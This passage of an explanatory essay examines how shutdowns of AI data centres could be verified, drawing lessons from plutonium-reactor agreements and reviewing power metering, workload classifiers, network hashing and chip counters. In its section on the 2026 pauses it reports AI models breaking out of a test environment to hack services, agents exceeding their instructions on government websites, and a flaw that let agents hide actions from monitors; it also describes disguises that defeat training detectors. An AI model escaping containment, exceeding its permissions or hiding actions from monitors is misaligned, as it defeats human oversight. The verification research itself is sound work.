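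*Money for replacements* determined when the last reactors closed. Two agreements failed to close them while there was no working replacement for their heat, and they shut down only after new fossil-fuel capacity was on its way. The 24 reactors that had already closed needed no replacements, so this condition applies to plants that do something useful besides the forbidden work. It also applied to chemical plants. In 1997, American and Russian officials agreed to tie the conversion of Russia's former weapons plants to specific commercial projects there. Libya joined the Convention in 2004, too late to meet the conversion deadline, and the members changed the rule so that it could turn its plant at Rabta into a medicine factory.

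### Would it work on an owner that wants the plant?

A sceptic could object that this shows only that countries keep promises to give up things they no longer want, and the history of the reactors supports the objection. The Soviet Union and Russia closed ten of the reactors between 1987 and 1992, before any agreement required it. Kovchegin attributes the closures to arms reductions, shortage of money and public alarm after the Chernobyl accident. When the 1994 agreement was signed, the US energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, said that both governments thought continued plutonium production "makes little sense in this day and age", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Agrees to Close Reactors, End Production of Plutonium*. Podvig (2008), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, considered it extremely unlikely that Russia would ever need to produce such material again.

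Even the lists of reactors may have been selective. The 1994 list has 13 American reactors, one fewer than the 1997 list. It omits the K reactor at Savannah River, which the United States was then keeping on standby and permanently retired in 1996.

Selection also affects how much a verifier can learn from a visit that finds nothing. If a visit has a 50% chance of detecting a restart and a 1% chance of a false alarm, a verifier who initially put the chance of a restart at 1% would lower it to 0.5% after finding nothing. One who started at 30% would lower it to 18%. In the first case, most of the confidence comes from knowing that the owner has little reason to cheat, rather than from the visit. Neither country is known to have attempted a restart, so the record also provides little evidence of how well annual visits would detect one.

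The best reply is that Russia did want three of the reactors. It needed their heat badly enough to let one agreement lapse and miss the deadline in another, but it still closed them once it had a substitute. An agreement can therefore change an owner's interest in a plant. This reply is limited because Russia wanted the heat and did not need the plutonium. North Korea wanted the plutonium itself, or was at least bargaining with it, so nobody could have offered it a substitute in the same way.

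Such agreements may also be worth making while the owner is uninterested, because the interest may return. Relations between Russia and the United States are far worse than in 1997. If Russia now wanted more plutonium, it would find the shaft of one Seversk reactor full of concrete and clay, and two others there stripped of their equipment. However, by 2020 Russia had disposed of none of the 34 tonnes of plutonium covered by the 2000 agreement, an amount equal to more than twenty years' output from the last three reactors. Russia said in 2016 that it would not use this plutonium for military purposes, but if it changes its mind, it only needs to take the material out of storage.

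## What it would mean for an AI data centre to be idle

Some researchers want governments to be able to shut down AI data centres as they have shut down reactors, and to let rivals check that the sites stay shut. An AI data centre is a building full of specialised chips, mounted in servers that often hold eight each. A fast network links the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one model. The site also needs a large power supply and a cooling system. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, draw about 130 megawatts. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, so such a site gives off more than six times as much heat as Yongbyon's small reactor.

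The chips do two kinds of work. *Training* creates or changes an AI model by adjusting the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. *Inference* runs a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Training runs are usually measured in *FLOP*, the number of arithmetic operations they take.

An owner could promise to stop in three different ways:

- *power off*: no AI chip at the site runs at all;
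- *run but do not train*: the chips may run finished models but may not create or change any;
- *train only below a limit*: the owner may train models, but only with less than an agreed number of FLOP.

An owner that has only promised not to train AI models can keep every chip busy with other work and still comply, so the verifier has to find out what the chips are computing. If the owner has promised to keep the chips powered off, the verifier only has to find out whether they are running.

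### Power off in a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, has published a treaty text that uses all three commitments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need none. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with a connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility.

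The upper limit is lower than the amount of computation developers already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods keep getting more out of the same computation.

Article VII of the draft requires continuous on-site verification of how owners use their chips. Under its third paragraph, if the available methods "cannot provide sufficient assurance", the owner must power off the hardware, and inspectors or approved instruments must continually verify that it stays off. This rule might apply widely at first because, according to the notes to the article, current remote monitoring technology probably has security flaws. Until better tools exist, owners have to either accept permanent on-site inspection or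 switch their chips off.

When the IAEA could not verify Iran's nuclear activities, its board had to decide what to do next. Under the draft, doubt alone is enough to require the owner to switch off its data centre, without anyone accusing it of cheating. But the United States and China could each veto decisions by the technical body that makes this assessment, so either could block an order aimed at its own data centres. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and response.

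### Checking that the chips are off

According to Scher and Thiergart, the simplest way to shut down a data centre is to unplug the whole site from its main and backup power supplies. Cutting only the grid connection is not enough, because large data centres have generators. Training with 10^24 FLOP on H100s takes about 900 megawatt-hours, which diesel generators could supply from roughly 230,000 litres of fuel. A verifier would also want the owner to disconnect the generators or empty the tanks.

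A sealed meter that records a site's total energy use can help show that the site was idle between visits. If a closed site draws one megawatt for lighting, security and ventilation, it uses about 4,400 megawatt-hours in six months. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP on H100s would add about a fifth to that, regardless of how many chips shared the work. A run of 10^26 FLOP would add about 90,000 megawatt-hours, which the owner could not explain away. Newer chips use less energy for the same work, so small runs on them would be harder to detect.

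The meter can't separate power used by chips from power used by fans. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, an owner that diverted the whole one-megawatt allowance could run about 770 H100s. They would pass 10^24 FLOP in 38 days but would need ten years to reach 10^26. Cutting the allowance to 100 kilowatts would extend the time needed to pass 10^24 FLOP to just over a year.

Infrared images can help show from outside whether a data centre is idle. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run constantly and the cooling system keeps pace. A site that normally draws 130 megawatts should look very different when it is off. But the images can't show which computers are producing the heat. If the building also houses a bank's ordinary servers, the owner has a good reason to keep part of it running. Under the draft treaty,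 states should avoid mixing AI chips with other hardware for this reason.

At a mixed site, the owner could unplug only the AI servers, and cameras or visiting inspectors could confirm that they were unplugged. This is easier than confirming that a centrifuge is at rest, because a server with no power cable is plainly not running. Scher and Thiergart's clearest example is a data centre with its AI chips stacked on a table instead of mounted in racks. Inspectors would still have to check serial numbers and examine some of the servers, because a stack of empty cases would look the same.

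Suitable cameras are hard to get. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out that nobody sells the tamper-proof cameras the IAEA uses. It suggests an ordinary commercial model with a built-in security chip and digital certificates, but the available documentation does not confirm that this camera adds the time and place to each image. Without a reliable timestamp, someone could present an old picture of unplugged servers as a new one.

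### Hours instead of months

For a data centre, the production time *P* is the forbidden amount of computation divided by the combined speed of its chips. If one H100 achieves about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in training, 100,000 of them achieve about 4 × 10^19. They would reach 10^24 FLOP in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
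|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast. By their figures, 16 H100s take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and 10^26 in 12 days.

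If the chips are still in their racks, the restart time *R* may be so short that it gives almost no warning. The interval between visits, the analysis and the response must then take less than *P* in total. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP and 100,000 chips, that means less than seven hours, so even daily visits would be too infrequent. Inspectors living at the site could raise the alarm at once, but governments would still have to agree on a response and carry it out the same day.

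A limit of 10^26 FLOP would allow more time for inspection, analysis and response. If analysis takes one day and the response two weeks, inspectors could visit every 14 days. With the six-month response assumed for Yongbyon, no inspection schedule would be frequent enough, because 100,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP before the response was complete.

Which of these limits matters depends on what the owner already has. Scher and colleagues set their limit at 10^24 FLOP, below the level at which they expect models to become dangerous, and developers have already released models trained with more. Another model trained with 10^24 FLOP would add little to what a leading developer has, just as 8 kg of plutonium would add little to Russia's 88 tonnes. For that developer, *P* is the time needed to train a better model than it already has, and that training may take 10^26 FLOP or more.

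Existing models can also shorten *P*, as the plutonium in spent fuel did at Yongbyon. An owner can resume training a finished model instead of starting from nothing, and 100,000 H100s would pass the draft's 10^23 limit for such work in 42 minutes. If other governments fear what a finished model can do when run, *P* is only the time needed to load it onto the chips.

The draft's requirement for continual verification is consistent with this calculation. Its plan to concentrate chips in a few known sites, where other states could disable them more easily, is meant to shorten *D*, the response time. The draft also allows for devices that would switch off chips remotely, but the two council members would have to agree before using them, so a government that restarted its own chips could refuse.

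### Slowing the restart

Switching off a data centre's power is a freeze. The owner could get closer to disablement by moving the servers to sealed storage outside the building. At eight chips per server, 100,000 H100s fill 12,500 servers. If crews could reinstall 500 servers a day, putting them all back would take 25 days.

Only part of those 25 days would count as warning time, because a data centre can start work before it is complete. Half the servers can do half the computing, whereas a reactor with half its cooling pipes makes no plutonium. If the owner starts using servers on the day they are reinstalled, the chips pass 10^24 FLOP in less than four days. They reach 10^26 after about 41 days, compared with 29 if the servers had never left the racks. Storing the servers delays reaching the larger limit by only about 12 days, half the time that reinstallation takes.

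The extra days help only if the verifier learns promptly that someone has opened the store. Checking a passive seal once a month would be too slow, so the store would need an electronic seal or camera that transmits its data. The store could also be in another country, though North Korea refused this for the parts removed at Yongbyon. An owner whose chips were abroad would need the host country's cooperation to start reinstalling them.

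Another option is to leave the servers in place and remove the network equipment that connects them. Scher and Thiergart explain that large-scale training needs fast links among thousands of chips, while a few dozen to a few hundred closely linked chips are enough to run a finished model efficiently. Without the network, a single eight-chip server would need about 36 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and ten years to reach 10^24. However, the servers could still run smaller models separately, researchers are finding ways to train over slower connections, and the owner could buy replacement switches, as the owner of a closed chemical plant can buy ordinary pipes and pumps.

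Destroying the chips would be equivalent to dismantling a weapons facility. A state that wanted to restart would need new chips, and if it could not buy any, it would have to build an industry to make them, which is slow and hard to hide. Scher and colleagues were not convinced that the longer delay was worth losing the use of the chips. Their draft treats a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, so an owner cannot keep working chips by reporting them as broken.

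Neglect ruined Yongbyon's two unfinished reactors, but idle chips lose value mainly because newer ones are better. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or more than sixfold in four years. The draft treaty would largely stop this improvement by banning research into more efficient AI chips. The ban would make secret data centres harder to power and conceal, but it would also keep stored chips useful for longer.

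### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, made an early and cautiously hopeful case for learning from nuclear agreements. He found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, although weaker earlier ones had missed serious violations. He argued that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale training would be no harder than what nuclear inspectors had already managed. Researchers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early, with legal powers they could extend quickly. He also thought states would probably be less willing to bear the costs than in the nuclear case, because AI security was a lower priority for them.

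Later work has mostly kept the comparison but is more specific about what is missing. Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of development, though physical access to data centres could often take their place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows the IAEA's practice of checking a plant's design during construction, which could help rule out hidden rooms full of chips. In 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure monitoring devices built into chips, the main tool Baker wanted governments to prepare, and thought good ones were still two to five years away.

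Baker was mainly concerned with secrecy, cost and legal authority. The agreements that worked with a few visits a year also relied on features of the plants, and data centres share only some of those features.

A data centre with its chips in place can restart quickly, whereas a closed reactor that has lost its fuel or pipes cannot. Moving the chips into sealed storage would delay a restart by weeks at most. A developer competing to build the most capable model would also have a strong reason to restart, unlike the owners of the reactors at Hanford and Seversk.

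Large data centres are easier to detect in operation than centrifuge halls because they draw far more power. The centrifuges in VERTIC's estimate for North Korea would together draw less than a hundredth of the power that 100,000 H100s need. This advantage disappears when the owner divides the chips among smaller sites. A thousand H100s draw about 1.3 megawatts, and the building that holds them could look from outside like any other with a few busy servers.

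Unlike a reactor, chips can be moved to another site. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so one large truck could carry 125 of them. Their 1,000 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in 29 days at any site with enough power and cooling. Moving all 12,500 servers would take about a hundred such loads, which satellites or guards would have a fair chance of detecting. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and approval for any transfer. A trained model is harder still to contain, because it is a file that someone can copy over a network. Inspectors can't learn how many copies exist elsewhere by counting the chips in a sealed hall.

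The plutonium reactors had no other use that a shutdown would interrupt, except for the three that heated Siberian towns. But every AI data centre has permitted uses, and the draft treaty would let owners keep running existing AI services. Scher and colleagues price 100,000 H100s at about $3 billion and put the useful life of an AI chip at only a few years, so an owner that left the chips off for a year would lose a large part of their value. Owners and customers would therefore press for permission to run the chips, and a long shutdown might be acceptable only for chips that nobody needed.

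In defence of the comparison, nuclear inspectors do not always rely on occasional visits. Scher and colleagues cite the two resident inspectors whom the US nuclear regulator keeps at each commercial power plant. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Two inspectors at each would make about 1,000, about four times as many as the IAEA had in 2010, and round-the-clock cover would take more. That would be expensive, but would cost little compared with the chips. The stronger objection is that, although an inspector on site can report a restart within minutes, no government has shown that it can stop another state's data centre within hours of such a report.

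### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, although no treaty required it. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI paused some work in its research clusters, starting with inference by its most advanced models in settings where they could run code or reach the internet.

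In August OpenAI announced that it had also stopped *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company saying that its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

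The companies stopped particular kinds of work but did not commit to powering off their chips, which they could use for something else. A power meter or an infrared image could therefore have shown a busy data centre throughout a genuine pause. To confirm the pause, an outsider would have needed records of which jobs the chips were running.

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in September, for the second time in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. The company said it would not resume until it was confident in additional safeguards,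 and that it expected to need more pauses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead links the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

OpenAI announced both its pause and its restart late. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, but OpenAI did not announce it until the 25th. It announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after resuming. In 22 days, 100,000 H100s could perform about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 76 times the draft treaty's limit for a single run. OpenAI had never promised to tell anyone when it restarted, but a rival government that relied on its announcements would have learned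 of the restart far too late.

The reports also rely on OpenAI's own account of what it stopped. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the company's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. On 22 October they disclosed several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

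### Outsiders inside the companies

Both companies have since agreed to let outside evaluators see more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic's staff may share almost anything with them except user data, legal material and details of model architecture. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can ask for redactions in categories defined beforehand but cannot forbid publication.

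Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It gives information on computing and training as an example, and someone verifying a pause would need to see that information. An embedded evaluator could examine it privately and publish only a conclusion.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then verify or falsify in public reports. Apollo is concerned with the risk that a model covertly works against its developer, but the format would also suit a shutdown. A company could claim that a particular hall drew less than 100 kilowatts between two dates, and an evaluator with the meter data could confirm it without revealing anything about how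 the company trains its models.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that tests of a finished model come too late. They could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a released model also would not show whether its developer had kept training during a pause. Apollo has an interest in the matter, since OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November.

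Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. This matters for a pause because an evaluator who sees only the models and documents that a company selects can't rule out a training run on an undisclosed cluster.

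Even full access might not satisfy a foreign government, because the company chooses its evaluators and they have so far studied the risks of its models rather than whether its machines are off. The draft treaty would have American and Chinese inspectors approve large training runs in person, so neither country has to rely on an evaluator chosen by the other's companies.

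## Checking a data centre that keeps running but must not train

A treaty could forbid or limit training while letting data centres keep running, as the companies' pauses of 2026 did. Owners would keep most of the income they would lose by powering off a site, but the verifier could no longer rely on the simplest evidence of idleness, which is low power use and little heat. The same chips can switch from answering customers' questions to training a model within an hour, and they draw power and give off heat either way.

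According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a verifier must establish that declared work is what the owner claims, that known data centres do nothing else, and that no other data centres exist. The paper identifies six largely independent sources of evidence for these claims: features built into the chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

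### The rhythm of training

In each step of training a large model, thousands of chips calculate how the model should change, each using its own share of the data. They then exchange results so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. The chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and because the chips are synchronised, the whole building's power draw rises and falls with it. Inference has no such shared cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

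*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to detect training's repeated cycle of calculation and data exchange with a meter on a data centre's power supply. In the paper's model of a training site, calculation takes up 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange.

The difficulty is that the beat drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheated processor or a congested cable can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency found 98% of training runs when the beat was steady, but only 23% when it typically wandered by 0.4 cycles a second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that physicists use to follow wandering signals in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves:

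- it cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each;
- in each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second;
- it searches for the path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping about.

The score of a path is

(sum of *L* − sum of *J*) / 36,

where *L* is the natural logarithm of a frequency's strength divided by the median strength in that frame, and *J* is the number of frequency steps the path moves between one frame and the next. A frequency three times as strong as the median adds about 1.1, while moving to the neighbouring frequency costs 1. A path can therefore afford to follow a strong line that drifts slowly, but gains little by hopping between random fluctuations. The detector reports training if the best path scores above a threshold that only 1% of recordings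 without a large training run exceed. In one example the threshold was about 0.91, and a recording of inference scored 0.73.

At that 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found at least 96% of training runs from a single five-minute recording, even with the largest drift that Kimpson and colleagues tried. This is within four percentage points of the best that any detector could achieve on the same data. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. Averaging over a full second smooths out the beat and cuts detection to about a third, so an ordinary electricity meter that stores one figure every quarter of an hour would be useless.

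### From five minutes to a day

A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a 1% false-alarm rate for each would produce about three false alarms a day at a compliant site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the recordings into one running test with a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a site. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms.

They also tested the detector against an owner who knows how it works and tries to disguise the training. Most of the disguises failed. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the running test caught 44% of such runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would not necessarily catch the rest, because some of the undetected runs looked too much like an innocent site for evidence to build up.

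In small-scale tests, disguised training took 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same result. The disguise that added the least computation is the one that escaped detection in 13% of runs, while every run using the disguise that added the most was caught within six hours. Better tuning reduced the smallest increase from 93% to 81%. The tests used a model with 30 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times smaller than leading models, and nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a large model.

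If it were, the owner's production time *P* would nearly double. A site with 100,000 H100s, which could otherwise pass 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, would need about 56 days to get the same benefit. An alarm on the first day would leave governments almost eight weeks to respond. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the disguised run would take about 13 hours instead of seven, so an alarm after six hours would leave governments about seven hours to respond.

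The main limitation is that Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the power traces. They based the training part on published descriptions of real sites, but they had to construct the inference part themselves and have not compared it with measurements. Owners treat facility-scale power data as proprietary. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (April 2026) noted that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The October figures begin to fill this gap, but a real inference site might produce more false alarms than the simulated one.

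Even a perfect detector of this kind would find a rhythm that is not unique to training. Some scientific programs repeat a similar cycle, and large batches of inference and the chips' own power controls can too. An agency that restarted the test every day at 500 sites would also expect a purely statistical false alarm about every two days. An alarm would therefore be a reason to inspect the site, like a broken seal, not proof of a violation.

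### Measurements on real chips

A probe clamped around one chip's power cable records far more detail than a meter on the building. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used such a probe to make 1,610 recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was 97% accurate on model families it had not been trained on. One disguise reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, but a further test raised it to at least 98%.

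A classifier of this kind learns from examples of both training and permitted work. Kimpson tried a detector that learns only from permitted work and flags anything different. This suits an agreement under which owners declare everything they run, because the verifier does not have to guess what a violation would look like. On a single H200, a successor to the H100, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second recordings that contained training, disguised or not. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, usually about three seconds after they began.

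The detector raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and ran inference for less than half an hour. The rate for a busy chip could be several alarms an hour. Even at one alarm per 8.8 hours, a verifier with a separate probe and alarm for each of 100,000 chips would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. To avoid this, the verifier would have to combine evidence from many chips, which Kimpson did not test.

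A detector based on permitted work also needs a trustworthy reference set of recordings of that work, which serves as a baseline just as a verified stock of uranium does. If the reference omits something the owner is allowed to do, the detector usually raises the alarm whenever the owner does it, so the mistake soon becomes obvious. If the recordings are corrupt, the detector may stay silent during real training. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made, and should occasionally test the detector by running a training job themselves. In one of Kimpson's tests, a working detector flagged every recording of known training, while a faulty one that had seemed equally quiet flagged only 0.17% of them.

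References also go out of date. A reference made from a few minutes of inference on a single day flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. Detectors developed elsewhere can also be unreliable. When Kimpson applied two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to his own recordings, one labelled every recording of a model reading its users' prompts as training. The other rarely made that mistake but entirely missed one of the hidden training runs.

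### Measuring how much instead of what kind

Under a promise to train only below a limit, the verifier has to know how many operations each run took, because the rhythm of a permitted run looks much like that of a forbidden one. Total energy use is an unreliable measure of the number of operations, because the energy used per operation varies. On an older Nvidia chip, the A100, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the precision of the arithmetic. Even at one fixed precision, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied.

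Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this uncertainty leaves room for. Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. With their measurements, the hidden work that a verifier cannot rule out, as a fraction of the same capacity, is the smaller of

2.14*h* + 0.26 and 2(1 − *h*).

The first expression is the limit set by energy. It grows with *h* because the energy used by declared work becomes more uncertain as that work increases. The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The second expression is the limit set by time. It shrinks as declared work takes up more of the chip's time, and the factor of 2 allows for hidden work in a less precise format that runs twice as fast. Both limits equal 1.16 when *h* is 0.42, so a verifier with only an energy reading could not rule out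 hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip can do at the declared precision.

Real chips may never reach this worst case, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. The fraction that could be hidden shrinks if the verifier can repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions and measure its energy use directly. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, it falls to 5.9%.

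Whether 5.9% is small enough depends on the limit in the agreement. If it also held for 100,000 H100s at the training speed assumed earlier, the hidden work would pass 10^24 FLOP in about five days and 10^26 in about sixteen months. Power metering combined with repeated work could therefore support a high limit on training, but not one as low as the draft treaty's.

### Recording traffic and repeating the work

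To repeat an owner's work, the verifier needs a reliable record of it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would create this record where a data centre's cables leave the building. The device computes a *hash* for everything that passes in or out. A hash is a short string of digits that acts as a fingerprint of the data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the data from the hash alone.

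The verifier receives only the hashes and their arrival times, while the owner keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes and asks for the data behind them, which goes to a separate secure computing cluster. That cluster checks that the data matches the hashes and then repeats the computation. If the owner claims that a certain model produced an answer, the same model should produce that answer again.

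The verifier can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is. If only one record in ten thousand is false, the chance falls to 27%, and the verifier would need about 32,000 checks to bring it back to 96%.

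The design does not need a processor that both sides trust, which would be hard to provide because a manufacturer can hide changes inside a chip. Each side relies on its own equipment, and an optical splitter sends the owner a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the owner can confirm that only correct hashes leave the site but cannot alter them. The device also replaces certain technical details of each message with random values that both sides help to generate, because those details could otherwise carry hidden information.

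A record made at the building's edge does not show what happens inside, so the owner could still secretly train a model there. The device is meant to stop the results from getting out. The model's files would have to cross a monitored cable, and answers from an undeclared model would fail the check. This works only if there are no other cables or transmitters, so inspectors would have to watch the building itself. Tapping the traffic between chips could detect forbidden work more directly, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists analysing that traffic as an open research problem and expects the strongest versions of this approach to need redesigned hardware.

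Cankaya and colleagues had not built the device when they published the design. They estimated that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts.

### Why the answers should match exactly

Repeating a calculation on AI chips often gives a slightly different result, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. If a machine keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101. An AI chip adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and software.

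If a verifier tolerates small differences, an owner could use that tolerance to hide unreported changes. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of the differences are not random. Repeated inference gave exactly the same results when the chip model, software versions, number format and division of work among chips were the same. Only the batch size, the number of requests the chips process together, changes from moment to moment. Recording it requires one extra number each time the chips run the model.

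The verifier might not need the same hardware as the owner. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100, and used it to predict every digit of a small language model's results. The check then becomes pass or fail, and a mismatch can show that the owner used hardware or software other than what it declared.

A few programs give unpredictable results because they add numbers in whatever order the chips produce them. An agreement could prohibit these programs, which are now rare. The larger gap is that the experiments covered inference, not training. They can help confirm that an owner only ran finished models, but they don't show that a verifier could exactly repeat part of a permitted training run. Researchers also still need ways to recognise code and data that an owner has designed to mislead a verifier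 who repeats only part of the work.

### Counters inside the chip

The most direct way to enforce a limit on FLOP would be for each chip to count its own operations. The H100 already has counters that do this, but its makers designed them to find faults, and software can access them. Ansari considers them the cheapest option and the weakest against a determined owner.

The stronger proposals require new hardware. One would scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which stops working when its licence runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Another would seal the chip in an enclosure with a separate guard processor that monitors everything going in and out. This design is easier to protect physically, but the whole scheme depends on one component, and nobody has published figures on how much it would slow the chip down.

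Ansari classifies on-chip metering as needing further research because no working prototype exists. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. If work started at the end of 2026, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Software that recognises training from a cloud provider's own records, with a reported accuracy of 95%, can be used now, but only where the provider and its customers cooperate. Of the 20 mechanisms he reviews, those a treaty would need most are the least developed.

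Chips also require more trust than external devices, because a rival government would have to believe that neither the designer nor the factory had hidden a way around the counter. Ansari argues that the standard should be that tampering leaves evidence, as with IAEA seals, not that it is impossible. That seems reasonable for an enclosure, which inspectors can examine, but it is harder to apply to a change hidden among the chip's 80 billion transistors.

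| Method | What the verifier receives | What each side must trust | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter on the building's supply | Power draw, at least twice a second | The verifier trusts its own meter | Simulated sites only |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | A detailed record of the current | The verifier trusts its own probe and a witnessed reference | Measurements on single chips |
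| Network tap with repeated work | Hashes, then a pass or fail for sampled work | Each trusts its own devices, and both trust the secure cluster | Tap designed, exact repetition shown for inference |
| Counter inside the chip | The number of operations | Both trust the chip's design and manufacture | No working prototype |

### Sites that nobody declared

None of these methods works at a data centre that the verifier does not know about. North Korea's enrichment plants showed how long a site can stay hidden when it draws little power. AI chips, however, come from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and three firms make the fast memory they need. An agreement could therefore track every new chip from the factory onward, though the chips already sold would remain a problem.

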